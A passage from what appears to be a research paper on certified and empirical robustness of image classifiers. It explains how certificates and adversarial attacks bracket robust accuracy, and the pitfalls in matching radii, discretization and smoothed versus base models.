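Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 images at ε = 4. Certificates prove that the classifier is robust on 380 of them, and it gets another 450 wrong, either unmodified or under attack. The remaining 170 are undecided, so robust accuracy is between 38% and 55%. This range can only narrow, as better attacks lower the upper bound or better proofs raise the lower one.

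Both bounds need to refer to the same radius. A certificate at radius 4 and an attack at radius 12 do not bracket robust accuracy at either radius, because it may drop anywhere between them. Minimum-norm attacks make this easier because they give an upper bound at every radius, including the certified one. If an image has a certified radius of 3 and a successful attack at distance 7, its smallest adversarial change lies between 3 and 7. The image is robust at ε = 2 and not robust at ε = 8, and its robustness is unknown only between those two distances of 3 and 7.

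The certificate and the attack must also allow the same set of images. Levine and Feizi's deterministic certificate covers images with 256 levels per colour channel, but attacks usually work with continuous values. Before comparing the two, the evaluator should round each altered value to one of these levels, towards the original value so that the change stays within the budget, and check that the image is still misclassified.

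The largest obstacle is that research on attacks and research on certification usually study different models. The 12 CIFAR-10 models in the 2021 comparison are ordinary networks that classify an image in one pass. Smoothing can turn any of them into a certifiable classifier, but the certificate then applies only to the smoothed version. A network trained without the noise that smoothing adds may also do badly on the noisy copies. For the model that Croce and Hein trained against l1 changes, attacks therefore give an upper bound on robust accuracy of 59.7% at ε = 12, but no certificate rules out a much lower value.

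One could instead attack the smoothed model, but this takes a lot of computation. At λ = 5, each exact classification takes 2,550 passes through the base network, so AA's maximum of 9,250 queries would require about 24 million passes per image.

AA would also be a poor test of Levine and Feizi's classifier. The base network's input records only which side of the threshold a colour value is on. A tiny change almost never moves the value to the other side, so the gradient with respect to the image is zero almost everywhere. APGD and FAB rely on this gradient, so only the Square Attack would be useful. An adaptive attack could use a technique that Tramèr and colleagues describe, which runs the real model forwards but computes the gradient through a smooth approximation of the layer that blocks it. Without such a technique, the upper bound would probably be far too high, and much of the gap between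 the two bounds would come from the weakness of the attack.
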